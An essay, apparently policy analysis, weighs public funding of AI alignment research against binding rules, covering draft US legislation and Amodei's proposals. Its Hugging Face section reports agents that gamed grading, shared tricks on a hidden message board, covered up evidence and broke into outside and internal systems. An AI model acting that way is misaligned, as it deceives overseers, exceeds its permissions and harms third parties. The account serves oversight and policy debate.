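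Research may also need more time than a race allows. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) grants that premature rules could be badly designed, but warns that research could easily take decades to produce a mature understanding of the risks. Karnofsky proposes that companies adopt rough safety commitments early and revise them often. This could work well, provided companies don't weaken their commitments when a rival catches up.

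Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If each extra year lowered the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, which is a guess, two years would lower it by 2,000 in a million, 80 times the effect of the $10 billion research programme in the middling case. Delaying AI would also postpone its benefits, but anyone who ranks research funding among the government's best options has to compare it with delay.

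Rules can also create demand for research. In 1970 Congress ordered American carmakers to cut some exhaust emissions by 90 per cent, before anyone knew how to do it cheaply. The government later postponed the full cut, but by 1975 most new cars had catalytic converters. However, nobody can yet measure alignment as well as regulators could measure exhaust.

### When companies would use the research

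The dispute depends largely on the size of the alignment tax. The table shows what would probably happen with and without rules.

| | No rules | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| The method makes a system more useful | Companies adopt it to sell a better product | Companies adopt it anyway; the rule adds paperwork and may keep an old method in use |
| The method costs performance, time or money | Careful companies adopt it and fall behind; others leave it out | Every company under the law adopts it, but developers abroad may not |
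| Nobody has a method that works | Companies build more capable systems while researchers search | The government can delay the most dangerous systems, along with the good they would do |

AE Studio's preference for light rules makes most sense if alignment makes AI systems more useful. In *Making a conservative case for alignment*, AE Studio admits that many of its ideas are much more plausible if this is true.

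A single company can face all three situations at once. It will use RLHF without a law because customers like the result. It may skip strict isolation of a model during tests because that slows its engineers down. It has no reliable way to align a system far more capable than people, so a law requiring one would amount to a ban on building such systems. Legislators should therefore concentrate on precautions that already work but that companies have a reason to skip.

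### Lessons from clean technology

Economists have studied a similar choice in environmental policy. Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and two colleagues, in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), modelled an economy with a clean technology and a dirty one. Scientists choose which to improve, and each improvement builds on earlier ones. If buyers can easily switch between the two, the more advanced technology has the larger market, attracts the scientists and gets further ahead. Ignoring some small terms, the profit from clean research divided by the profit from dirty research is

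(*A*c / *A*d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

Here *A*c and *A*d are the productivity of the clean and dirty technologies, ε measures how easily buyers can switch between them, and α is the share of machines in production. If the clean technology is half as productive, α is one third and ε is 3, clean research earns (1/2)^(4/3), or about 40 per cent, as much as dirty research. A subsidy would have to multiply the profits from clean research by about 2.5 before scientists moved to it. Once the clean technology became more productive than the dirty one, they would keep working on it without a subsidy.

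A research subsidy can redirect scientists to clean technology, but people keep polluting while the scientists work. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore found that the best policy combines a research subsidy with a tax on pollution. A tax alone could also redirect the scientists, but it would have to be higher and would cost the economy more. Delay also raises the cost, because the dirty technology keeps improving.

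The model supports both public money and rules for alignment, even where one is already in place. Alignment involves the same two problems, since a company cannot collect the full value of its discoveries and does not pay for all the harm it causes. Binding rules also helped solar power, AE Studio's favourite comparison. From 2000, German law required grid operators to buy solar electricity at a high fixed price.

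The comparison with carbon fails in some ways. A government can tax each tonne of carbon, but it can't measure the expected harm from an AI model. The tax on GPUs that Jones suggested would fall equally on safe and dangerous uses. Carbon also builds up slowly enough for a government to adjust the tax, whereas a single AI accident might be irreversible. This is a reason to prefer firm limits for the worst risks. Clean power replaces dirty power, while an alignment method usually becomes part of the model that would be dangerous without it. If the method always costs something, companies will always have a reason to leave it out, so a temporary subsidy will not be enough.

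### The break-in at Hugging Face

Events in July 2026 tested both positions. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and that OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse to carry out cyberattacks.

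OpenAI's researchers accidentally gave more than 1,000 agents impossible tasks, according to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The agents found a way to cheat, then wrongly concluded that the grading system would fail them for it. They tried to learn how the system worked, shared tricks on a hidden message board and covered up evidence. Their attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. They also got into a cluster of OpenAI's computers and exposed some internal data to the public internet. Nobody at OpenAI noticed what they were doing for two months.

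Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack with the help of AI, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), the business professor Timothy Laseter warns that companies might hide such failures if reporting them led automatically to punishment. His warning is a good reason to punish concealment more severely than the failure itself, but it doesn't justify leaving reporting voluntary.

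The investigation supports the case for research, because a law requiring an investigation would not have given the investigators better tools. OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two of them from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In August they published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They did not have time to read the logs by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their admission that they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them.

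OpenAI also decided what the investigators could examine. They had six days on its premises and could see only some of the agents' activity from one week. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thinks the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems was probably more important than the part the investigators studied. A legal right of access would have solved this problem without any new science.

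The cause of the break-in is also an argument for binding rules. Branch (2026) points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that OpenAI chose the test conditions and deliberately left safeguards off. Better alignment might have kept the agents from trying to cheat, but stricter isolation and closer monitoring could have contained them even if they tried. OpenAI's strong commercial reasons to avoid such an embarrassment were not enough to prevent it.

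Before the Hugging Face break-in, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would miss many incidents like the break-in, which involved OpenAI agents still in internal testing. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that Europe's existing reporting law covered the break-in but may not cover future ones.

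American companies are still subject to existing law in the meantime. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. They object to the phrase "rogue agents" because it draws attention away from the decisions of OpenAI's managers. The law can punish those decisions only after they have caused harm.

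### What Congress has done

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its strictest duties would apply to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the main duties would be to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to have licensed auditors check every six months whether the company was following it. Catastrophic risks are foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. Companies could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day.

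A year's fine for one violation would total $365 million, enough to make the $200 million method worth adopting. But the auditors would compare the company with its own plan, so it could avoid the cost by promising less. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi similarly complains that a company could easily write risk reports that satisfy the law without changing what it does.

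Companies would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In return, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, which is its most disputed provision. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws that came with no federal rules. The new draft includes federal rules, but its transparency and audit duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

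The sponsors then split the draft to get it through several committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills containing most of the draft cleared the House Science Committee in July. None had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to another committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

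Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by the start of December. Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Trahan was revising the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. If Congress does not pass the bill before the term ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

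By then Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto by President Trump. AE Studio's advice to present alignment in terms that conservatives accept therefore still matters, although the Republican Congress it was written for is about to end.

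### Trump, Amodei and the charge of capture

Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*). Later that month, six AI and chip companies signed a nonbinding safety commitment at the White House. In *Slippery slop*, Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, quotes Trump's promise of "tremendous self-regulation". Khan replies that product liability and consumer protection law already apply to AI companies, and that Congress should add mandatory testing.

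The administration has not always used a light touch, however. In June Trump signed an order asking companies to submit advanced models for voluntary review before release. About two weeks later, after a report that users could get around one model's safeguards, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably block foreign users, so it withdrew both models everywhere. The government fully lifted the controls on 30 June. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, complaining that the approval requirements kept changing and were always secret.

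This episode weakens AE Studio's prediction that a Republican government would not accept costly safety measures. It also shows that without a law, companies may face sudden orders from officials instead of light rules. A published standard with a right of appeal would be more predictable for companies and might restrict them less.

Amodei's legislative outline of 30 November is the most detailed proposal from the head of a frontier lab. It would apply only to frontier companies and has five parts:

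- risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally;
- tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with power for regulators to block training, internal use or release;
- outside evaluators inside each company, with access similar to an employee's;
- the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work;
- capability thresholds that a model may not pass without matching improvements in safety.

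The outline applies to internal use, so it would have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It does not give values for the thresholds, and nobody could set them well without better science. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws and companies to remain liable for harm. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a complete ban on superintelligent AI instead.

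Since October 2025, David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to protect itself from competitors. In August 2026 he compared the proposed testing body to the DMV, the American driving licence office, saying models would wait in a queue while China moved ahead. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026) quotes both remarks. Delay is a real danger, which a law could reduce by setting a deadline for each review. Rules that exempt small companies and bind Anthropic itself weaken the charge of capture, but large companies could still influence how officials apply them.

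People who want stricter rules have the same suspicion. Ramos argues in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong* that companies should not run the body that judges their products. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated among congressional offices provides some evidence for this suspicion. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi considered the bill far too weak a federal standard to justify overriding state laws. Anthropic answered that the draft was only for discussion and that it would revise that part.

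Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, disagree with both camps. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want many defences, of which alignment is only one. They consider resilience, or society's ability to withstand attacks and failures, the most neglected. If they are right, a government looking for neglected work to fund should not assume that alignment comes first. Hugging Face stopped the attack, which is evidence for resilience, but defenders may not keep up with much more capable agents, and stopping an attack does not correct the model that carried it out.

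### How funding and rules support each other

An audit is limited by the quality of its tests, so if a government funded public tests for rare and delayed failures, its rules would also be more effective. Regulators could replace a weak test without waiting for Congress to amend the law.

Audits also need trained people who do not depend on the companies. METR acknowledged in its report that its work relies on good relationships with them, which gives even an independent investigator a reason to avoid offending them. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the June draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with the $10 million that Congress allowed its predecessor. Some of that money could pay for alignment researchers to spend six months with an audit team and for auditors to spend six months in a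 laboratory. Companies would find it harder to capture staff with secure public salaries.

Binding rules can give researchers evidence that money alone cannot buy. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and examine their training data. A university team with a public grant could use this access to find out what in training led agents to hide their actions, and other developers could then avoid it. Companies have little reason to share this evidence voluntarily, because it may expose them to lawsuits.

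The companies could also pay for the research. A levy of 0.1 per cent on the $700 billion they were projected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026 would raise $700 million a year, enough for a government to start a programme of a few hundred million dollars. Regulators once let AT&T fund Bell Labs in much the same way, by charging telephone customers. Unlike a fine, the levy could be collected even if no one could measure alignment.

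Without a theory of alignment, a government can still require companies to report break-ins, keep their agents' logs, isolate dangerous tests and admit outside investigators. Even the conservative Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* proposed both mandatory incident reports and more money for neglected AI research in 2024, while warning against broad restrictions. A government should wait to require a particular alignment method until independent teams have tested it on several generations of models. If the method works but companies refuse to adopt it because it costs too much, more research grants will not persuade them, and the government will have to require it.
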